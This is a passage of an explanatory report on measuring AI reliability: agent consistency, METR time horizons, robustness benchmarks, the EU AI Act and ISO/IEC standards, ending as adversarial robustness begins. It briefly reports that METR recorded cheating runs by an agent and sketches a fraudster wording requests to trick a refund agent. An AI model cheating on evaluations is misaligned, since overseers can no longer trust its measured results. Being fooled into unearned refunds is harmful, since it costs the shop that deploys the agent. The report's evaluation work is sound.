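- Outcome consistency improved little and remained low for all the models.
- Discrimination, the ability to give successes more confidence than failures, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
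- Most models already coped well with faulty tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions still caused trouble for many, although the newest models generally did somewhat better.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. The cost also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard to budget for.

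Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the difference may come from the formula, because a small model that fails a hard task in all five attempts gets the maximum consistency score for that task.

The study does not cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It used only one harness for each benchmark, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a harness can change a score. The two benchmarks have 26 and 165 tasks, which cover a small part of what agents do. Running the agents at zero temperature may have made some look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The language model that judged whether agents broke rules can also make mistakes.

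### Why safety has its own score

The paper's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a serious violation counts as 1, a medium one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1 percent of tasks and behaves perfectly in the rest would therefore score 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85, almost the same as a perfectly safe agent's. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety.

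The separate score still needs care, because an agent with a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99. Someone choosing between the two agents would have to look separately at how often violations occur and how severe they are, and the paper reports both. On tau-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, and serious violations were rare.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

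Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that measuring reliability separately from capability is redundant, since a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. They accept this for a perfect model, but reply that leading agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail very differently, as Agents A and B do.

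Under the formula, an agent with an average accuracy of 50 percent can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0 to 1. If testers run each task often enough, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy or below 0.96 at 99 percent. The objection is therefore nearly right about tasks that agents have almost mastered, although even at 99 percent accuracy, the chance of eight successes in a row on a task can be as low as 92 percent. It is wrong about a refund agent that handles 85 percent of cases correctly, which could be failing on the same 15 percent every time or on a different 15 percent each day.

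The other objection is that people do not always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that suggests the same ten ideas every time isn't much use, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to unexpected events. The researchers answer that users can give each dimension a different weight or leave it out. That is sensible for a business choosing its own software, but it would work less well for comparing products, since a seller could leave out whichever dimension its product did badly on. The objection also applies mainly to identical outputs and steps, because someone who wants varied ideas still wants a useful list each time.

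Reliability matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer can discard a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but a refund goes out as soon as an agent issues it. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to regular use.

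Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody can list all the requests, websites and tools that an agent will meet. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), however, argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the traditional methods still work if whoever makes a reliability claim specifies what counts as a failure, the conditions of use and the evidence. A shop could do this for a refund agent, since it knows its own policy and has records of past customers. It would be much harder for the developer of a general-purpose assistant.

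### Easy questions, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models are reliable as well as capable, using 544 prompts that almost anyone can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped in fours, with an original question and three close variants in each group.

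The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4). All five scored 100 percent on the corresponding pass@4 measure, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

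Much of the drop from single tries is expected from repetition alone. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The 85.8 percent figure reflects robustness as well as consistency, because the variants change the question.

The questions are not a fair sample of easy questions either. An original question entered the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The researchers also wanted failures with "shock value", meaning ones that would look absurd in such a capable model. Failure rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. Vision errors made up 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text.

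Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of score, as one news article shows. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent and concludes that it "fails nearly 8% of the time". But 8 percent is the share of families in which the model got at least one try wrong. On single tries, the top five models were wrong only 2 to 4 percent of the time.

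### Half the time or four times out of five

For longer tasks, the best-known measure that takes success rates into account is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that the agent is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

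METR runs an agent six times on each of its software tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time. It has this form:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

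Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for later models, taken from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
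| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The choice of success rate can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true order could differ.

For all six models, the 80 percent horizon is about 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The table stops in April 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

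Many jobs require a success rate far above 80 percent. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape, its 99 percent horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

An agent can have a 50 percent horizon without having an even chance of success on every task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which places it somewhere between Agent A and Agent B. The 80 percent horizon also depends on both which tasks an agent can do and how consistently it does them. A company that wants to know whether an agent will repeat a particular success has to look at repeated runs of that task.

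The horizons themselves are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. METR (2026) reported that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. How METR counts cheating can affect the estimate even more. According to Metavert, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

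The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

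A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems find tasks that take people 2 minutes almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This particularly affects 80 percent horizons, because GPT-5's, at 25 minutes, falls in the range where task length has little effect on difficulty.

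Results on real work may be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Inconsistency may not be the cause, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

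### "Perform consistently" in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". The Act doesn't define "consistently". The most natural reading is that performance must not decline over time, so a system that is 90 percent accurate at launch should not be 70 percent accurate two years later. Agent B would meet that requirement if 50 percent were an acceptable level, because it is right half the time every month.

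Article 9 leaves more room for a requirement about repeated runs. It requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance. A program that shortlists a job applicant on one run and rejects the same application on the next is not sorting applicants by merit, even if its overall error rate is steady. A regulator could make this argument under Article 9 or under the European Commission's broad definition of accuracy. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so courts have not had to choose between the readings.

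Neither article specifies how many times a provider must repeat a test. Until a harmonised standard does, the Act does not clearly forbid a provider from reporting accuracy based on one run per test case.

Even the narrower reading would require more than a test before launch. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one version of a system may no longer hold once someone changes its model, instructions, tools or workflow, so the provider has to retest the affected parts. This will be difficult for a company that builds its product on another firm's language model, because that firm may update the model.

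Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in all k runs. They base the organisational side of their approach on the voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator.

The FDA comes closer to requiring repeated runs. It requires makers of retinal diagnostic software to measure how results vary with the user and the camera. This kind of repetition is useful for an image classifier because the variation comes from taking another photograph. No regulator appears to require the equivalent for agents built on language models, which can give different answers even to identical input.

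## Robustness to changed conditions

A system can behave consistently in a test and still fail when conditions change. The skin-cancer detector gives the same photograph the same score every time, but it may give a different score if the same mole is photographed in a dim room. A system is robust if it keeps a stated level of performance under a stated kind of change.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

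Suppose the provider advertises the detector in a brochure as "robust to poor lighting". In the provider's tests, darkening the photographs by 10 percent reduced recall (the share of melanomas that the detector refers) from 90 to 88 percent. When a clinic uses the detector in a windowless room, recall falls to 60 percent. The clinic cannot prove the brochure wrong, because the provider did not specify how poor the lighting could be or how far recall could fall.

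*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as a relation with four parts. A tester has to specify all four before testing.

| Part | What it settles | Detector | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable | Recall | Share of cases handled correctly |
| Modifier | What changes | Light in the room | Wording of the customer's request |
| Domain | How far it may change | From a dim corridor (100 lux) to a bright surgery (1,000 lux) | Any rewording in English that keeps the facts the same |
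| Tolerance | How much the target may move | 3 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The clinic could now refute the claim by finding one room within that range where recall drops below 87 percent. In symbols, a target T is robust if, for every condition m in the domain,

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, d is the distance between the target's ordinary value and its value under that condition, and α is the tolerance.

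The formula covers every condition in the domain, so the claim is false if the change exceeds the tolerance in even one condition. Most benchmarks instead report an average over conditions. The formula also counts improvements as changes. If a detector's recall rose from 90 to 96 percent in bright light, the change would exceed a tolerance of 3 points, so a tester who only cares about falls should specify that only falls count.

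Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the choice of target. Freiesleben and Grote mention a field study in Thailand of a program for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that IDx-DR detects. The program could not grade many of the photographs because nurses had taken them in poor light. It may have been robust if the target was accuracy on the photographs it graded, but it was not if the target was the share of patients who got a result. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. For example, if a change of camera turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, 30 patients get different advice.

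### Corrupted pictures

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, in 15 ways, including blur, fog, snow and digital noise, at five levels of severity. A foggy picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct label stays the same.

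Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the benchmark compares each model's errors with those of AlexNet, a model from 2012. For each corruption c, testers add up the error rates E over the five severity levels s and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios:

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s,c) ]

If a model gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent of the pictures wrong at the five levels of fog, its total is 300. If AlexNet's total is 400, the model's ratio for fog is 75 percent. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition. ResNet-50, a standard model of the late 2010s, scored 76.7 percent.

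Artificial damage is easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly how severe it is, but performance on it may be a poor predictor of how a system will handle the changes it encounters in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that models which coped better with artificial changes often did little or no better on photographs from new sources. A provider who wants to know how well the detector will work on photographs from another brand of phone therefore has to collect photographs from that phone.

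### New places and later dates

WILDS, a set of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, tests models on real changes of this sort. One dataset contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether each image shows a tumour. Researchers trained a model on images from three hospitals, tuned it on a fourth and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2 percent on new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3 percent at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also had a standard deviation of more than six points across training runs that differed only in their random starting values, so testing one trained model at one new hospital can easily give a misleading result.

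A drop like this may have two causes. The model may have learned something peculiar to the first hospitals, such as how they stain tissue, or the new hospital's images may be harder. Another WILDS dataset, in which models identify the use of land or buildings in satellite pictures, helps to separate the two. Its training pictures are from before 2013 and its test pictures are from 2016 onwards. The model's accuracy in its worst region was 32.3 percent, compared with 48.6 percent when the researchers included pictures from the later period in the training data. About 16 points of the error therefore came from the change in data, and the rest from the difficulty of the task.

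Testing on later data is also the usual way to measure drift, the gradual loss of performance as the world changes. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this with five datasets in *Wild-Time* and found an average performance drop of about 20 percent. The size of the drop depends on how many years separate the training and test data, so it is not a general rate of decay.

After release, providers can look for drift by comparing new inputs with the training data. This takes little work because nobody has to supply correct answers. The comparison would reveal, for example, that patients had begun to send sharper photographs from newer phones, but not that the right answer for a given input had changed. When the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers' messages look much the same, but many refunds that used to be correct are now wrong. Freiesleben and Grote describe a medical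 case in which both the inputs and the right answers changed. A dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but less common with the variants of 2022, so a model trained on the early symptoms would have missed later cases. To catch such failures, someone has to keep checking a sample of outputs against the correct answers.

### Reworded questions and altered numbers

Testers check the robustness of language models by changing the wording, layout or numbers of a question. An early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), varied only features such as spacing and punctuation in the examples given to a model. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from that year, differed by up to 76 points between layouts.

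Altering the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can carry out a method or has only memorised an answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates, so that a program could insert new names and numbers and calculate the new answers. Models tended to do worse when the numbers changed, and much worse, by up to 65 percent, when a problem included a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem about counting kiwis, the remark was that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted five.

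*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited versions of 279 difficult competition problems. Some edits left the original method of solution intact, while others changed the problem just enough that the method no longer worked. On the second kind, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Part of the loss is unsurprising because the edited problems were often harder. But the researchers also found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked, which is a failure of robustness and not just of mathematical ability.

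The models of 2026 are far better at mathematics than earlier models, but small changes to a task can still affect their performance. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had trouble with rewording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models answered easy questions inconsistently, partly because the questions were slightly varied.

All these tests require the tester to know how the change affects the right answer. "I'd like my money back" and "Can I send this back?" look like two versions of one request, but the second customer may only want an exchange. An agent that treats them differently may therefore be correct, even if the tester expected the same response to both.

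### Broken tools

An agent can also fail because something it relies on fails. Software engineers test for this by fault injection, deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest still works. Suppose the refund agent calls the order database five times per case, and testers make each call fail independently with a probability of 20 percent. An agent that stops at the first failed call finishes 33 percent of cases (0.8⁵), while one that retries each failed call once finishes 82 percent (0.96⁵).

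Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled such faults well. However, retrying is dangerous when the action has gone through and only the confirmation is missing, because the agent may, for example, refund a customer twice. A good test therefore includes lost and incorrect replies as well as calls that plainly fail, and checks the shop's accounts afterwards.

### How much was lost, or how much is left?

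Suppose system A falls from 80 percent accuracy to 60 percent when conditions change, while system B scores 50 percent throughout. System A keeps three quarters of its accuracy and system B keeps all of it. B is more robust by that measure, but A is still right more often under the changed conditions. In the extreme case, the program that always answers "no melanoma" has zero recall in any lighting, so no change in conditions can lower its recall.

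The problem arises with real models too. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. ResNet-50 scored 105 percent on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, even though it made far fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures. Its error rate had more room to rise because it was only 23.9 percent on clean pictures, compared with 43.5 percent for AlexNet.

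Which measure to use depends on the decision. A clinic choosing between detectors should compare how accurate each one is in its own rooms. The drop matters more to a clinic that has already bought a detector and relies on its advertised accuracy, because it needs to know how far accuracy will fall below that figure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also uses the drop, a measure it takes from machine learning, where researchers often report robustness as a gap in accuracy. A regulator who set only a maximum drop would approve system B and might reject system A.

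Researchers have a further question, which is whether a training method makes models robust or just makes them better at everything. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to answer it. They plotted many models' accuracy on ordinary data against their accuracy on changed data and found that the points lay close to a curve. The curve, β, gives the accuracy one would expect on changed data from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

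ρ = accuracy on changed data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Suppose models with 80 percent ordinary accuracy usually score 55 percent under the changed conditions, and models with 50 percent usually score 30 percent. System A then has an effective robustness of 5 points (60 − 55), and system B has 20 points (50 − 30). A researcher has reason to find out how B's developers trained it, but A is still the better choice for a customer because it is more accurate under both ordinary and changed conditions.

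Models that score the same on a standard test can perform very differently when conditions change. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, with ResNet-101, an older type of model. Both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2 percent.

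The comparison is hard to interpret because ResNet-101 was trained only on ImageNet's photographs, while CLIP's training images came from all over the internet and probably included sketches. Sketches may therefore not have been a changed condition for CLIP. When Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) accounted for each model's accuracy on data like its own training data, the advantage of models like CLIP shrank. This weakens the conclusion that CLIP's training method would help with changes its data did not cover, though it matters little to someone who just needs software that recognises sketches, since CLIP does so either way.

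Effective robustness is also hard to use in regulation. It requires results from many comparable models, and the provider of a new kind of medical device may have no others to compare. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects more generally that measures based on accuracy lack theoretical justification, and proposes one based on a theory of model validation. For most practical purposes, though, a provider can avoid the trap by reporting performance before and after the change and setting a minimum for each.

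### Article 15(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but does not define the term. Article 15(4) comes closest to explaining it, requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise within the system or its environment, particularly through its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The paragraph clearly covers a broken database connection and probably also covers a customer's unusually phrased request. Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks separately.

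The paragraph numbers in papers written before the Act was final can confuse readers. In the draft that *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, the duty of resilience is in paragraph 3. Legislators later inserted a paragraph on benchmarks, which moved the duty to paragraph 4. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which matches the Act's requirements to tests for language models, still cites 15(3) for resilience, but in the final text 15(3) is the duty to declare accuracy.

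The wording also changed, from the draft's "shall be resilient", which no system could fully satisfy, to "as resilient as possible" in the final text. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15(1). Read literally, "as possible" could require a provider to make every feasible improvement, even one that made the detector slightly better in dim rooms and worse everywhere else. An "appropriate" level lets the provider weigh that gain against the losses. Paragraph 1 sets the general standard for accuracy and robustness together, so it makes more sense to read "as possible" as requiring an appropriate level, but no court has decided the matter.

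Article 15(4) lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy protects against a failure only if the backup does not share its cause. A second database server would help the refund agent if the first one broke, but a second copy of the detector's model would make the same mistakes on dark photographs. A useful backup for the detector would be a nurse who retakes the photograph or a dermatologist who looks at the mole.

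The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Suppose the detector refers 180 of 200 melanomas, and the provider retrains it every month on the clinic's records. Dermatologists confirm the 180, but nobody examines the other 20 patients, so the clinic records their moles as harmless. Retraining on those records teaches the detector to classify similar melanomas as harmless. The records would also show a recall of 100 percent, since the detector referred every recorded melanoma. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, which here could mean examining a random sample of the people the detector did not refer.

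A model can change its environment even after it has stopped learning. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a program that estimates whether loan applicants will default. Better-off applicants learned how to get good scores, and after a few months disadvantaged groups were paying higher interest rates. The rule on feedback loops does not apply to a model that has stopped learning, so a regulator would have to rely on the general duty of resilience, which refers to interaction with people.

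Several researchers have tried to turn the paragraph into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists stress tests, drift detection, fault injection, redundant components and a way to hand control to a human. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues contains questions for providers about which events could trigger errors or faults and which measures make the system resilient to them. Both lists help a provider notice what it has forgotten, but neither defines what result would be good enough.

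### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

The main international standards on the subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They cover neural networks, which both the detector and the agent use.

Part 1, which the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC adopted as *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023), is an overview of existing methods. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, that definition sets no limit on the domain and allows no tolerance for a drop in performance. A skin-cancer detector, for example, could not meet it because no such detector works in complete darkness. Part 1 does distinguish three ways of gathering evidence: statistical comparison, formal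 proof, and experiment combined with expert judgement.

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, August 2023) deals with formal methods. These can prove, for example, that changing a particular photograph's brightness by up to 5 percent will not alter the detector's answer. Such a proof covers every brightness change in that range, including those never tested, but it applies only to changes to that one photograph and does not show that the answer is right.

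Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, though ISO/IEC lists its voting stage as closed. According to its introduction, statistical methods can explore varying conditions more widely than formal methods. For example, a tester could estimate a failure rate by trying thousands of combinations of brightness, blur and camera angle on thousands of photographs, but this would not prove the system robust.

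The series is therefore much more precise than Article 15(4) about methods, but it covers less. It addresses whether a network maintains its performance when conditions change, whereas the Act covers the whole product, including database connections, backup plans and retraining. A provider could follow all three parts and still have a detector that learns from its own missed melanomas. The European adoption of Part 1 does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

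### One standard for every sector?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave providers too much discretion. They reduce the definition of robustness to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and say the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. In their view, a standard that covers every high-risk system cannot specify those answers, so each provider will choose its own tests and thresholds and may comply only superficially.

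The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, takes the opposite view. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it wants a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary. A company that sells to both hospitals and banks could then follow one procedure, and a new kind of product would have a standard from its first day. Separate standards for every sector would take far more work to write and update. But the Centre also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, and Tamponi and colleagues reasonably doubt that a standard can be both general and prescriptive enough.

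Tamponi and colleagues' main example is less convincing. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers and conclude that even similar products need very different assessments. In one study, researchers tested a program for detecting kidney cancer against deliberate attacks. In the other, researchers trained a program for chest X-rays on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. But the kidney-cancer program was also trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from Aachen, so a change of hospital mattered there too. The comparison shows that the two teams chose different tests, but not that a general rule requiring both would have been wrong for either product.

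The four parts of the definition help show where their argument holds. Suppose a rule requires two providers of skin-cancer detectors to "test under relevant changes in lighting". One darkens its photographs by 5 percent and accepts a 10-point loss in recall. The other photographs patients in twenty real clinics and accepts a 2-point loss, and both have followed the rule. A general standard could require each provider to publish its target, modifier, domain, tolerance and result, so that a clinic could see which detector had passed the harder test. That would remove much of the harm from providers' discretion without a rule specific to skin cancer. But it would not stop the first provider from selling its detector, and a patient is unlikely to read the documentation. Only someone who knows how clinics photograph moles and how much harm a missed melanoma causes can say that 5 percent is too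 small a change and 10 points too large a loss.

Even the FDA's rules for a single product, retinal diagnostic software, set no general limit on how much results may vary with the user and the camera. But FDA staff review each device, whereas most EU providers will assess their own systems, so the lack of a set limit gives EU providers more freedom than it gives American device makers.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the European Commission's request to the standards bodies asks for general standards, with specifications for particular uses where relevant, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. Their proposal is similar. General standards would set the principles and vocabulary, standards for each field would list the relevant changes in conditions, and the standards bodies would maintain an online collection of good practice to which providers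 could contribute. The collection could be updated faster than a standard, but providers have an interest in contributing tests that their own products pass, so the standards bodies would need the staff and expertise to reject some of them.

### What should a robustness audit check?

A robustness test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions, while an audit assesses whether that and other evidence supports the provider's claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) aims to list what any such audit should cover. The researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them. Between July and August 2026, 128 people who work on AI rated each requirement from 1 to 5 and added comments.

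The final catalogue has 44 requirements in 16 categories. Some concern the evidence, such as whether the test data cover the relevant groups of people and operating conditions. Others concern the people involved, including the auditor's independence and access to the system. The audit must define its claim, the boundary of the system, the kinds of disturbance and any exclusions, which together cover much of the four-part definition. It must also specify when a change to the model, the data or the conditions of use requires a new assessment.

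The forty-fourth requirement came from the survey, in which two respondents pointed out that a product may depend on other companies' models, data or cloud services, which the auditor cannot inspect. The auditor should therefore identify these dependencies, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how the lack of access limits the audit's conclusion.

About 81 percent of the ratings expressed agreement, and every requirement got at least 72 percent. Respondents agreed most, at 88 percent, that audit tools should work with the system's existing software. They agreed least that auditors should choose which stakeholders to involve based on the stakeholders' exposure to failures and their knowledge. Respondents were more critical in their comments. They wanted common terms and measures but not identical tests for every product, and one warned against "over-burdening low risk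 systems". Others objected to treating dashboards or automated testing pipelines as essential, since a small provider can keep good evidence without them.

The high level of agreement is weak evidence that the list is right. Few people would disagree that auditors should check the quality of their data, and respondents never had to choose between requirements or consider the resources each would take. Only 8 percent of the 1,720 people invited replied. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 57 percent were aged 18 to 24, and only a third had taken part in auditing or assessing AI robustness. The literature search also required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical studies. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that nobody has yet tried the catalogue in a real audit.

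They advise standards bodies to agree on how providers must support a claim of robustness, rather than impose one test, metric or threshold on every system. This favours a general standard for the form of the evidence, with each field setting its own thresholds. Under such a standard, an auditor would have caught the problem with the brochure's claim about poor lighting, because they would have had to ask how dim the room could be. The standard would not have settled whether a detector that misses 40 percent of melanomas in a windowless room should be on sale.

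## Robustness to deliberate attack

A fraudster can deliberately word a request to fool an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds, and this changes what testers have to measure. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of wording a request makes the agent refund goods that nobody returned. Honest customers will hardly ever use such a wording, so the weakness barely affects the agent's error rate, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every day. The shop's exposure to fraud therefore depends on the worst input a fraudster can find, which an average over likely inputs doesn't measure.

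### The worst case in symbols

Testers first have to specify what the attacker may change, because an attacker who could replace a whole image could always get a wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) calls this specification an attack model. For images, testers commonly let the attacker change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. People barely notice such a change, so the right answer stays the same.

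Let x be a photograph, y its right answer, f the model and S the set of allowed changes δ. The loss ℓ is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The worst-case loss for that photograph is

max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

Developers who train for robustness try to make the average of these maximums as small as possible. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, then over n test photographs

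Robust accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

This is the share of photographs for which no allowed change produces a wrong answer.

Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition also covers every condition in its domain, but in a deliberate attack, the attacker can pick a different change for each photograph. Suppose testers try 100 photographs in ten kinds of lighting, and the detector is wrong about a different ten photographs in each kind. Its accuracy is 90 percent in any one kind of lighting, but zero against an attacker who can choose the lighting for each photograph.

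For very simple models, a tester can calculate the worst case exactly. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) studies linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the results, and classify the input by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose a photograph's total is 2 on the correct side of zero, and the weights have a combined length of 4 (the square root of the sum of their squares). A change of size ε can lower the total by at most 4ε, so no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Testers can rarely do such a short calculation for neural networks, so they either search for damaging changes or try to prove a limit on the damage.

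### Robust accuracy under standard attacks

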